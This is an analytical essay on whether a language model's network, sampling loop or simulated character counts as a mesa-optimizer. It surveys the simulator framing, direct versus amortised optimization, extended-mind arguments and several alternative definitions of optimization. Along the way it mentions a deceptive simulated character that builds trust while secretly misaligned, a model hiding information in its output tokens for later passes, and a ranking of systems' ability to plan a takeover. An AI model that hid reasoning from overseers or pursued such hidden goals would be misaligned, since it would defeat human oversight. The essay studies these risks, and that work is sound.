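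So the argument from outputs counts against attributing a search found in a transcript to the network. It does not show that the sampling loop fails the definition, because the loop has an internal structure of its own. Limiting the definition to search inside the network needs support from either the paper's wording or an account of what the network does when it writes a character's reasoning.

### Characters as patterns in the text

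The simulator argument is an account of this kind. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives a scholarly version of it, drawing on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The argument compares a language model to the laws of physics, which carry the world from one moment to the next. The laws apply to a chess player and a falling rock, and although the player is trying to win, the laws are not trying to do anything. In the same way, a network carries a text from one token to the next, whether the text is a planner's reasoning or a weather report. A planner who appears in the text is a pattern that the network carries forward.

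Bereska and Gavves hypothesize that, with enough optimization, a model trained to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. They call the things it simulates simulacra. Some are agents, such as the speaker of a persuasive speech about recycling, and some are not, such as a quiet forest with a stream. They also adopt a hypothesis from janus that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill. In their example of a story about a hero, including enemies improves the prediction because such stories usually have them, even though the enemies are bad for the hero. A network can therefore write the hero's plans without favouring the hero's goals.

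This lets us call the character an optimizer while denying that the network is one. In the Game of 24, the character's candidates, target and decision are all in the text. If the prompt instead described a player who wanted to miss 24, the same network could write an equally careful search for an expression that doesn't equal 24. The target would change without any change to the weights, so it seems to belong to the character.

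The character's search is more than a fiction. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* questioned whether a system that can reason about optimization can also optimize, and tested the claim by replacing optimization with other activities. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't necessarily photosynthesize, but one that can reason about arithmetic may be able to do some. Written search is more like arithmetic. If the character's comparisons really determine its choice, the user gets an expression that makes 24, just as if a person had found it. The search therefore still happens under the simulator argument, but in a different place.

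The "not a subagent" passage fits this argument, because Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "mesa-optimizer" for the network and exclude an agent that emerges inside it. A character is even further removed from the network, because it exists only over many passes. It can therefore be an optimizer without being a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves describe mesa-optimization as a model developing optimization processes that diverge from its training objective, "resulting in divergent goals for the simulacrum". This definition assigns the goals to the character and requires divergence, whereas Hubinger and colleagues allow for a "robustly aligned" mesa-optimizer, whose objective agrees with the base objective in every setting. Anyone who cites *Taming Simulators* to show that characters are mesa-optimizers is therefore using a different definition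 from the 2019 one.

Bereska and Gavves also limit the argument to models trained only to predict text. They leave out GPT-4 because of its further training, and say that reinforcement learning from human feedback creates an agent on top of the predictor. Today's leading chatbots have all had further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that such training refines one character, the Assistant. This would extend the simulator argument to these models, but only as far as the proposal is correct.

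A forum post, *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs*, raises a more basic difficulty by separating the alignment of characters from the alignment of the network. In one example, an engineer writes a prompt about an expert called Joe, and the network's best explanation of Joe is that he is secretly the demon Azazel, working hard to earn people's trust. The character is misaligned even though the network is predicting text as intended. The post concludes that misaligned characters are probably an easier problem than a misaligned network, but an additional one. It argues that simulating a helpful character "does nothing for the inner-alignment problem for LLMs", which is the problem of a network acquiring an objective other than the one it was trained on. This supports the view's focus on the network. It also means that the simulator argument cannot rule out that the network is an optimizer,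 because a network could simulate Joe while running its own search for some other purpose.

In the discussion of *Inner Misalignment in "Simulator" LLMs*, commenters disagreed about how likely search inside the network is. One argued that a predictor must not only simulate a world but also find the relevant information in the simulation and put it into words, and that for complex simulations those steps might require a powerful general search. Someone replied that a single linear transformation can turn the activations of a network's middle layers into a prediction of the next token, which is evidence against a search at that stage. Another participant guessed, with over 90% confidence, that training tends to produce mesa-optimization in some weak sense, and with 75% confidence that it does not tend to produce goal-directed mesa-optimizers in text predictors without further training.

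The most damaging comment for the simulator argument was that the word "simulator" describes only a model's behaviour and implies nothing about how the network works inside. If so, the argument breaks the rule that the argument from outputs relies on. A network's ability to play many characters with opposite goals doesn't show that it isn't an optimizer, just as a transcript full of searching characters doesn't show that it is one.

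### Scaffolds, samplers and single chains

For a scaffold, the view gives a clear answer. In Yao and colleagues' scaffold for the Game of 24, code did the selecting, as the tree search does in AlphaZero. The whole arrangement is an optimizer by design, and GPT-4's part in it does not make GPT-4 a mesa-optimizer. (A scaffold that an automated search had produced would need separate treatment.)

The same answer applies to a sampler that selects among texts, although its objective can be learned. Karan and Du's sampler scores texts by the network's own probabilities, so the score comes from training, but programmers wrote the search. If a learned objective is enough, as has been suggested, this is mesa-optimization. The exclusion of hard-coded optimization rules it out, along with AlphaZero, whose estimates of who will win are also learned.

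A single chain of thought is difficult for this view to account for. No programmer wrote the search, so the view's supporters have to say that the network has learned heuristics for writing a search, and that these become a search only when the sampling loop runs. Hubinger's remark about heuristics complicates this answer, because he would count a bag of heuristics that guides a planning process, and in a chain of thought the heuristics both guide the process and generate it. He probably meant a planning process inside the policy, but that reply again relies on the boundary around the network.

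It is also unclear whether writing out a search makes internal search less likely. If the reasoning about bits applies, a network that can search in its context has less need to search within a pass. But that reasoning was about hard-coded search, and it may not apply to written-out search, because *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also lists the ability to store and recall intermediate results among the factors that favour mesa-optimization.

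Researchers who hold this view look for search in the network's activations. If they found none within any forward pass, a reasoning model would not count as a mesa-optimizer, even if it wrote out a harmful plan and carried it through. Mikulik would not find that reassuring. He thinks the main claim behind mesa-optimization is that a trained system's own goals can differ from its reward, and he is happy to drop the further claim that such systems are well described as optimizers. In the same exchange, Shah said he worried that readers of the 2019 paper think mostly about agents with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He wanted them to test their safety proposals against any system that could reasonably be called goal-directed. A reasoning model can be goal-directed without any search inside a single forward pass.

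## The view that network, sampler and context together are the system

The 2019 definition can also apply to the whole loop. On this view, the running combination of network, sampler and context solves a Game of 24 puzzle, so a search through written expressions is internal to the system. People who hold this view can accept that no single forward pass contains a search, but they have to explain why the system's boundary belongs around the loop and where in the loop the objective is.

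### Solving a problem or recalling a solution

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a forum post from before reasoning models existed, distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good answer. A direct optimizer works on the problem in front of it by generating options, scoring them and choosing the best. For a problem $s$, possible answers $a$ and a score $R$, it computes

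$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

afresh each time. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer. Training fits its weights to examples $(s_i, a_i)$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $L$ measures how far its answer is from the one in the example. Given a new problem, the network computes $f_{\theta^*}(s)$. The name comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation needed for training is spread over many uses that each need little.

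A chess program that searches a tree of moves is a direct optimizer and needs only the rules and enough computing time, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Extra time improves a direct optimizer's answer to the problem at hand, and can lead it to behave in ways it never has before. An amortized optimizer's performance depends on its training data and how well it generalizes from them. Many systems, such as AlphaZero, combine the two methods. Millidge thinks people also combine them, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning in new ones.

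Direct optimization is very close to what the 2019 definition requires, so Millidge restates the concern about mesa-optimizers by asking whether training an amortized optimizer tends to produce a direct optimizer inside it. This could happen within one forward pass. For example, language models can learn to fit a line to data points in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. But he thinks powerful optimizers would be hard to build in a single pass, which has a fixed length and no recurrence or branching.

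A mesa-optimizer could also form across several linked passes, if earlier passes send information to later ones. His example was a language model that hides extra information in its output tokens and uses it in later passes. He expected this to be difficult in ordinary text generation, but noted that a scratchpad is almost entirely for sending information forward. In a footnote, he added that chain-of-thought prompting elicits "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

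Millidge uses "mesa-optimizer" for something that no single pass contains, which Hubinger's narrower usage would exclude. They differ only in usage here, and Millidge says he is fairly uncertain about this part of the post. The distinction between amortized and direct optimization is more helpful. Each forward pass in the Game of 24 is amortized because it applies a function that training has already fixed. The loop, by contrast, generates expressions for the four numbers it is given, compares them with 24, and can run longer on a harder puzzle. If direct optimizers are riskier because extra computing time can take them far from their past behaviour, then the loop shares some of that risk even when no single pass does.

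The loop is a weaker direct optimizer than a tree search because a chain of thought tries only what an amortized network makes likely, while a tree search can in principle try every move. Millidge illustrates this limit with the example of asking a model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. A model trained on today's text would predict today's speculation about the solution. Similarly, a model might learn what written searches look like and reproduce their form without benefiting from the steps.

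### The comparison with recurrent networks

A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input and $h_t$ is what the network has kept from earlier steps. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the ability to save and recall information favours mesa-optimization, and they give recurrent networks as a simple example. A system with such a memory can store intermediate results, so it can continue a computation after producing an output.

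They also thought that work on recurrent networks that learn new tasks without changing their weights came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research at the time. In a typical task, a network tries each of several slot machines with unknown payouts, then uses what it has stored in its hidden state to keep playing the best one. Sceptics replied that this is weak evidence of search, since any good strategy would sample the machines before settling on one.

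The argument for counting the loop as an optimizer doesn't depend on whether those networks really searched. If a recurrent network did compare options over many steps, no single step would contain the whole search, yet the passage about memory suggests that Hubinger and colleagues would still call the network an optimizer. The loop is similar in that its weights are fixed and its state changes at each step. Anyone who counts the recurrent network as an optimizer but not the loop has to identify a relevant difference between a hidden state and a written context.

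One possible reason to treat the context as external, unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, is that text consists of discrete tokens. A hidden state can contain thousands of finely graded numbers, while each sampling step adds at most about 17 bits to the context. This limits how quickly the network can store its results, but the context can grow to hold nearly 17,000 bits in a thousand tokens. Coarse storage doesn't make a memory external, either. If engineers rounded the numbers in a recurrent network's hidden state, its search might get worse, but it would still take place in the network. The key-value cache also makes the difference less clear in practice.

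People can also read tokens, whereas a hidden state is usually unintelligible. But Hubinger and colleagues want researchers to develop methods for finding out whether a network is optimizing, and for what. If a readable search counted as external, those methods could never find a mesa-optimizer, because any search they made readable would no longer count as internal.

Outsiders can edit both a recurrent network's hidden state and the text in the sampling loop. But a recurrent network receives new input and its own hidden state through separate channels, while in the loop input and memory are both tokens in the same text. If a user inserts "8×4−8 = 24, all used" into a chain of thought, the false statement takes the same form as the model's own conclusions. This makes it harder to separate the system's memory from its input, even if everything the model wrote counts as internal.

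Randomness is a weaker candidate because many search methods rely on random draws, including the genetic algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues mention as possible training methods. The loop can also search without randomness.

In an online discussion of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, one participant described a game that seemed to distinguish the two kinds of memory. A player has to announce a secret number in a scrambled form that is practically impossible to reverse, then reveal the number later. A recurrent network can choose a number and keep it in its hidden state. A transformer that has only the scrambled version in its context can't recover the number. The participant conceded that adding random bits to the input would solve the problem, because the transformer could use them to recompute the same number at each step. A hidden chain of thought is a simpler solution, as it is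 in the game of twenty questions.

Someone else in the discussion thought the big practical difference was that GPT-3 doesn't control the history, whereas it would control a recurrent memory. This fairly describes pretraining, when the network predicts existing text and its own choices never enter the context. It is less accurate once the model reads its own output. If the network gives a token a probability of 0.99, the sampler nearly always picks that token, and later passes read it. The network can therefore store information in the context for later use, though it can't erase it. If the whole loop is the system, the sampler's influence on the text is also internal. The objection is stronger for scaffolds that summarize, cut or replace the context, because code outside the loop then controls much of the memory.

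Another argument in the same discussion was that history and recurrence are not really different, because a large enough network with access to the whole history can recompute anything a hidden state would have held. This helps explain how GPT-3 could do so much without recurrence, but it also weakens the case for treating the loop as the system. If the network can redo all the earlier work in one pass, that pass could contain the whole search, and the context would only be its input. The context matters as memory when it holds results that a single pass couldn't recompute.

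### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation, people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

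Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of a cognitive process if we would readily call it part of one had the same thing happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. A surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, just as someone could tamper with the notebook. A person with an unusually slow connection to her own memory would still have beliefs, so Otto's slower access does not show that he lacks them. Anyone who objects that Otto has to perceive the page is assuming that the notebook is outside the system, which is the point in dispute.

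These replies apply fairly directly to a context that outsiders can edit, that grows one token at a time, and that the network receives as input. The context also meets most of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers give for Otto's notebook. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, trusts what it contains, and wrote the information down because he had accepted it. A network receives its context at every pass and has no other record of the search. The trust condition is more doubtful, because a model sometimes rejects its own earlier statements and didn't write the user's messages.

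The parity principle is compatible with the 2019 requirement that an optimizer have the right internal structure. Clark and Chalmers compare how processes work, as well as what they achieve. A lookup table would not pass their test merely by giving the same answers as Otto and his notebook.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that a close connection to a process doesn't make something part of it. They open their reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells, for example, make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. They argue that deciding whether a notebook is part of Otto's mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention. Piredda (2017), in *The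 Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa accept extended cognition as logically possible but think the evidence is against its actually happening.

Their condition on meaning matters less for the loop, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a mind, only a search and an objective, and conventional words could represent both. The objection about coupling still applies. A user who answers the model's questions and a search engine whose results enter the context are both coupled to the loop, but few people would call either part of the optimizer. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that parity arguments either include too much, which he calls "cognitive bloat", or leave unsettled how finely to describe the roles being compared. Contexts and hidden states both store candidates in a coarse description, but they work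 differently in a fine one.

A supporter of the loop view can defend this boundary without relying on coupling. After the prompt, the network, sampler and context together produce every token of an ordinary rollout, with no new information from outside. This makes the loop a natural unit while the rollout lasts. The boundary is less natural for an agent that uses a search engine or exchanges messages with people during the rollout.

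### Paper, files and databases

The comparison between context and paper can support more than one view. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the context window to paper for humans and to the tape of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A person may multiply reliably with pencil and paper and fail without them while following the same rules, which illustrates how much a search can depend on its workspace. But the paper also separates the workspace from the "finite program that knows the domain", and someone who thinks only the network counts could identify the network with that program. A supporter of the loop view could answer that a Turing machine includes its tape, so a search on the tape is a search by the machine.

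*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory as a tool that changes the model's task. The model only has to recognize and use the material that a memory system has selected, rather than recall the relevant history itself. This account leaves interpretation and judgement to the model, so it places the memory outside the model, but the two could still form a larger system.

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, goes further and argues that a transformer with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, rather than a transformer with a tool. His theorem is about the cost of finding an item in a store of $N$ pages when the model can read one page at a time. If nothing indicates where the item is, it may be on the last page the model tries, so the search takes $N$ reads in the worst case and $(N+1)/2$ on average. A tree-shaped index, in which each index page divides the remaining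 pages into $b$ groups, reduces the number of reads to at most

$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

With 1,000 pages and ten groups per index page, a search takes at most 4 reads, compared with an average of about 500 without an index. If the model adds a page at each reasoning step and searches the store each time, the total number of reads over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^2$ without an index and as $T \log T$ with one.

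Mainen tested this with random codes, storing 500 entries on 50 pages. GPT-4o-mini read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When he scrambled the index, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which shows that the model was using the index. He also gave models sorted pages without an index. A model can search these by opening the middle page, ruling out half the store, and repeating. GPT-4o-mini still needed 21 reads, but the newer GPT-5.4 needed 5, close to the theoretical figure for repeated halving. To do this, GPT-5.4 had to use the results of earlier reads to choose each next page, so this is a clear case of a search across many passes.

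Models did not always use the store. With 200 encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, GPT-4o-mini was 27% accurate and in most trials never opened a page of entries. Mainen attributes this to competition from the model's existing knowledge of the topics, and concludes that a store extends a cognitive system only if the model uses it.

The theorem shows that an index reduces the work of searching a store. It doesn't show that the store is part of the system, since the same formula would apply to a clerk looking for a book in a library. Adams and Aizawa could accept the whole proof and still treat the file system as a tool. The theorem also concerns storage outside the context, because Mainen treats the context window as the page that the model reads at each step.

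Khan and Lipizzi (2026) argue in *Memory in the Loop* that a store can serve as an agent's working memory if reading and writing are very fast compared with a reasoning step, which takes about a second. A store in the same process as the agent responds in about 100 microseconds, while a networked database takes about 110 milliseconds. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed time budget for memory in each turn and counted how often an agent repeated an action it had already taken. The agents repeated none of 12 actions with the fast store, but an average of 7.2 with a delay of 110 milliseconds, which left no time for a single lookup.

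Speed alone was not enough. In another test, agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once per run, so Khan and Lipizzi add that the loop must be built to consult the memory. They concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of coupling can prove that a store is part of a cognitive process, and claim only that a fast store can play the role that researchers already assign to the context window. If a memory must be used to count as part of the system, the context is a better candidate than a file or database, because it enters every forward pass automatically, though the network may still give parts of it very little weight.

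### Where the objective is written

The 2019 definition also requires an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". In the Game of 24, the prompt states the target, and the prompt is part of the context. If the loop is the system, it therefore contains an explicit statement of its objective. But the network has to apply that statement to an expression and produce a judgement such as "no" or "all used", so the working objective depends on the weights as well as the prompt.

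With many requests, more of the standard has to come from the weights. Suppose a user asks for a good opening paragraph without explaining what "good" means. If the character first writes that the paragraph should be short and avoid jargon, the context then contains an explicit standard. If the character only writes "the second draft is better", the context contains a verdict but no standard. The network may represent a standard in its activations, or it may have produced the verdict by rules of thumb, and we can't tell which from the text.

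In best-of-n sampling, an objective written into the scoring code is fully explicit, but it is internal to the system only if the system includes that code.

| Where the standard is | Example | Explicitly represented? | Inside the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Make 24" | Yes, in words | Yes |
| Generated criteria | "It should be short and avoid jargon" | Yes, once written | Yes |
| Network alone | "The second draft is better" | Unknown | Yes, if it exists |
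| Scoring code | A program that checks the arithmetic | Yes, in code | Only if the boundary includes that code |

An objective in the prompt isn't necessarily evidence that the loop, rather than the network, is the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues consider mesa-optimizers that don't represent the whole base objective internally and infer parts of it from their environment during each run. A network trained to follow instructions could work similarly, with a general aim in its weights and the details in the prompt. The network could then have an objective of its own even though the instruction "make 24" is outside it.

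Including the prompt in the system also means that a new message can give the system a new objective. The definition of an optimizer allows this. It fits less well with the paper's account of a mesa-objective as one that training found, because here the user supplies at least part of the objective.

In the comments on the forum version of the 2019 paper's introduction, a commenter and one of the paper's authors discussed a related problem about code outside the network. Their example was Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much total reward will follow each possible action, and simple code takes the action with the highest estimate. The commenter argued that a trained Q-learning agent behaves as if it were optimizing the game score, although it isn't actively searching at any given moment. The author was not sure that such an agent should count as a non-optimizer, because taking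 the maximum is a rudimentary form of optimization and the network's estimates literally represent the agent's objective if training has gone well.

The author contrasted this with methods that train an agent's policy directly. Those agents are supposed to score well on an objective without necessarily representing it, and the commenter agreed that one of them would have been a better example. The author was still "quite confused" about Q-learning agents, and claimed only that one could plausibly call them optimizers without also calling the directly trained agents optimizers.

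The network in a Q-learning agent only produces the estimates, so the author was evidently willing to treat the network and the surrounding code as one system. This is some precedent for treating a language model and its sampler the same way. Counting the code as part of the system doesn't make the agent a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote the code that takes the maximum.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks because a Q-learning network estimates reward, whereas a language model outputs token probabilities. Choosing the highest reward estimate serves the agent's objective, but the most likely token does not necessarily bring an expression closer to 24.

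## The view that the definition gives no clear answer here

People who draw the boundary around the network and people who draw it around the loop both assume that the 2019 definition gives a yes-or-no answer once the boundary is fixed. Other researchers doubt this. Some think optimization comes in degrees, some think nobody knows exactly what "search" means, and some would use a different definition. It might then be unclear whether a loop that makes 24 by writing and rejecting expressions is an optimizer.

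Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no precise definition. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger named two alternatives to their definition: the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having goals when that helps to predict it, and a definition by Alex Flint.

### A matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, says that some systems meet the wording of the definition too easily. Sparse linear regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data using few variables, arguably searches according to an objective. A transformer's attention mechanism arguably does too, since it scans many inputs and reweights them. The post says it is unhelpful to call these optimizers and not meaningful to ask whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization. Its concern is mesa-optimization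 that could lead to catastrophe, which it says mainly requires long-term planning.

They place systems on a spectrum of this ability. A powerful language model that has a long context and reasons step by step is near the low end. They think such a model would struggle to plan a takeover, but they don't rule it out. A model that also has a good memory is in the middle, since it can write plans on a scratchpad or in a database and use them for later actions. A hypothetical AI that simulates large parts of the world, such as the public's reaction to a political event, and takes whichever action has the best simulated result is at the top. A character solving the Game of 24 belongs at the low end. Today's agents, which combine long chains of thought with stored files, fit the description of the middle.

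They explain why they expect no sharp line with the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics instead of looking ahead through a tree of moves. Those heuristics come from years of play, including many games with enough time to search properly, so the move approximates the result of a search even though the grandmaster isn't searching. The authors think a forward pass works in much the same way, using a messy stack of heuristics with some features of search. They note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, still plays very well without its tree search, with a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength. But they add that this doesn't show whether its network simulates moves or has heuristics good enough to replace the simulation.

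If a forward pass is like a grandmaster with one second to move, the sampling loop that produces a chain of thought is like the same grandmaster with an hour and a notepad. There is only one player, so it makes little sense to ask whether the hour of analysis is internal to the one-second player. This favours treating the loop as the system, although the notepad brings back the dispute about Otto's notebook.

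The spectrum's weakness is that it combines two scales. It ranks systems by how well they plan, but the grandmaster example concerns how much search happens at one moment. A model that never searches within a forward pass might still plan well over months if it had a large enough memory. So it isn't clear which scale the authors are using when they say that GPT-3 does a bit more mesa-optimization than GPT-2. One commenter was somewhat interested in how much mesa-optimization was happening, but more interested in what cognitive work a model does and for what purpose.

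### What counts as searching

In *Searching for Search* (2022), NicholasKees and janus wanted to work out what researchers should look for inside a network, and found that they didn't know what "search" is. Monte Carlo tree search clearly qualifies. People disagree about natural selection and about gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in training. All three produce candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine the next ones, but humans often search in other ways.

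People sometimes search by compressing the options. Chess masters remember a position by grouping the pieces into familiar patterns, which leaves them fewer possibilities to think about. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that their patterns leave out most possible arrangements. People also search over constraints. A chess player may look for threats first, because any good plan has to deal with them, and someone planning a long trip knows that nearly every plan includes a flight. The items a person considers this way may not be candidate solutions.

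NicholasKees and janus suggest asking where a search gets its bits of optimization. In the Game of 24, a character given 4, 7, 8 and 8 could write, "24 is 8×3, so 4, 7 and 8 must make 3. 4+7−8 = 3." The character reaches the valid answer, 8×(4+7−8), without rejecting any expressions. Three numbers allow roughly a hundred combinations, or about 7 bits, compared with 13 or 14 bits for four numbers. The first sentence therefore provides about half the bits before the character has written any candidate. The 2019 definition allows a search over plans, strategies "or similar", but it is unclear whether that includes ways of splitting up a target.

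In a related online discussion, one researcher used "search" for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. Another objected that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves sets of linear equations without trying out candidates. He reserved the word for methods that evaluate many options, and considered human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people evaluate perhaps a few dozen. Both ways of making 24 are searches in the first researcher's sense, provided the loop can handle other numbers and targets. In the second researcher's narrower sense, writing out three expressions barely qualifies and the 8×3 method doesn't.

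A later attempt to tighten the definition, published in 2024, broke search methods down into ten kinds of step, such as generating, evaluating, merging and splitting options. The resulting definition covered any process that starts with a set of options for actions, outcomes or points in between, and keeps producing new sets until it chooses one action. Its author believed that this covered everything people could reasonably call search, but was too broad to be useful for finding search in a network.

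A reader replied that language models already search in two ways. They evaluate every possible token at each step, and, when prompted, they can reliably list ten options, rate them all and select the best. The reader expected that if artificial general intelligence arrived within a few years, the second kind of search would make it possible, not a search hidden deep in the network. The author answered that a network doesn't need to search to produce a probability for each token, and took no position on whether it does. He or she agreed that search through scaffolding is possible and much easier to identify, but thought it hard to know how powerful it will be without understanding the network's internals.

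Neither of them needed a definition to recognize the ten rated options as a search. The word's vagueness causes the most trouble when researchers look for search in a network's activations, where they don't know what a candidate would look like. When the candidates, the ratings and the choice are all in the text, and the choice really depends on the ratings, the loop does what the standard examples of search do, so doubts about the word do little to make this case unclear. The harder question is still whether the search belongs to the network or to the loop.

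### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposes a definition that doesn't mention search. An "optimizing system" is a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. It can start from a much larger set of configurations, called the basin of attraction, and it keeps moving towards the targets when something disturbs it.

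His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with the guess $x = 1$ and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size of 0.001. The rest of the last term is the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$, which is lowest when $x^2 = 2$. If someone overwrites $x$ with a different positive number while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program ends with the same answer, as long as the number isn't too large. (A small negative number would send it to −√2.) Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one ball, they all come to rest somewhere else.

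In the Game of 24, the system would be the computer running the whole loop, and the targets would be texts that end in a valid expression. A researcher could test the loop's robustness by inserting a false sum into the chain of thought or deleting a rejected candidate. If the character notices the problem and still reaches a valid answer, the loop is an optimizing system, at least with respect to disturbances of that kind. The loop isn't robust to them if the character builds on the false sum. Unlike the square-root program, the loop can't overwrite its mistakes, so it can recover only by writing more text.

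The boundary of the network doesn't matter to this test. Flint doesn't assume that an optimizing system has a separate part that does the optimizing. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, but no single part of it drives that growth. He compares Filan's question about whether a liver is an optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". He would ask only whether the whole is an optimizing system, not which part is the optimizer. Similarly, the question of whether the network or the loop is the real optimizer may have no answer.

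But a sampling loop is less like a tree than this comparison suggests. Flint uses "duality" for the extent to which an observer can separate the engine that optimizes from the object it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic because the system can still work after many changes to the vase but few to the robot's code. The loop looks similar if it can recover from changes to its text, since scrambling the network's weights would disable it. That gives some reason to call the network the engine, even in Flint's terms.

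His definition also ignores how a system reaches its target. A network that had memorized an answer for 4, 7, 8 and 8, and wrote it regardless of what anyone inserted, would do better on the test than a network that searched and sometimes made mistakes. NicholasKees and janus found that the idea doesn't apply well to a network's internals. An image classifier narrows a huge variety of images down to one label, layer by layer, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people.

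Another objection is that the definition covers too many simple systems. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions would count any system that settles into a stable state, though people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. A reviewer of Flint's post thought that an agent must also learn, meaning it can steer towards its goal without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. The reviewer argued that if we ignored learning and talked only about "optimization risks", we would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from those for AI.

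### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work on mesa-optimizers, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process constructs an option, evaluates it and tries again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and can't go back to try another. Every action it takes affects both the result and the choices available later.

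The 2019 definition covers only selection, and Demski doubts that this was obviously the right choice, since a controller can be powerful without comparing any options. A thermostat is a controller that senses the temperature and corrects it, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat with no explicit target. Some systems involve both processes. A chess program acts as a controller during the game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection. A good selection process also has something like a controller within it, because each evaluation takes computing time and it must select what to try next.

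Making 24 is selection at the level of whole expressions, because the character can try them in any order, a failed attempt doesn't change the value of 8×7−8×4, and only the final answer counts. But it is control at the level of individual tokens, because the network can't take back a token, each token affects all the later ones, and the loop follows one path. The controller within the search decides what to try after 8×4−8.

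The selection and control analyses put the optimizer in different places. In the selection analysis, the optimizer is the sampling loop, because a selection process has to include its options and their evaluations. In the control analysis, the optimizer is the network, which steers the text. The network's boundary then matters because it separates the controller from its surroundings, but the network's internal workings don't matter, since Demski judges a controller by how effective it is.

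| Definition | The optimizer when a character makes 24 | Does the network's boundary matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | The network, the loop or neither | Yes, it decides what is internal |
| Flint | No single part; the running whole is an optimizing system | No |
| Demski, selection | The loop | Only in that the system must extend beyond it |
| Demski, control | The network | Yes, but its internal workings don't |

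Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, though he says he is probably still somewhat confused. His suggestion fits the sampling loop well, since we can analyze the same tokens either way. When the model is solving a puzzle, the choice between them matters little. But consider an agent that sends emails. It can compare drafts in its chain of thought, which is selection, but it can't unsend the one it chooses, so control better describes what it does in the world.

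People are still proposing new ways to divide the concept. In 2026, *Optimisation* distinguished selective from predictive optimisation, but left open how to classify behaviours such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users.

### The case for a structural definition

Defenders of the 2019 definition can object that these alternatives let in too much, and they would be partly right. Demski counts a thermostat as a controller, and Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system. But Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts out where it is supposed to end up, and a molecule that gets out doesn't return. Demski thinks someone could devise a measure of control that gives bottle caps a very low score. Anyone who wants the word "optimizer" to pick out dangerous systems will find both definitions too broad, though neither was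 meant to do that on its own.

Hubinger gave Filan a stronger argument, that knowing a system's structure helps to predict what it will do in new situations. One of the paper's authors developed this argument in a forum discussion, saying that any description of a system as pursuing an objective will break down somewhere. If we know that the system makes decisions by evaluating X internally, we can expect the description to fail where that evaluation doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system. But if we know only that the system looks as if it pursues X, we can't tell why the description works or when it will stop. The other participant had objected that an internal objective can also be a poor guide, because an agent may plan with a model of the world that makes sense only in situations like those it trained on. The author replied that the structural view lets us predict this failure.

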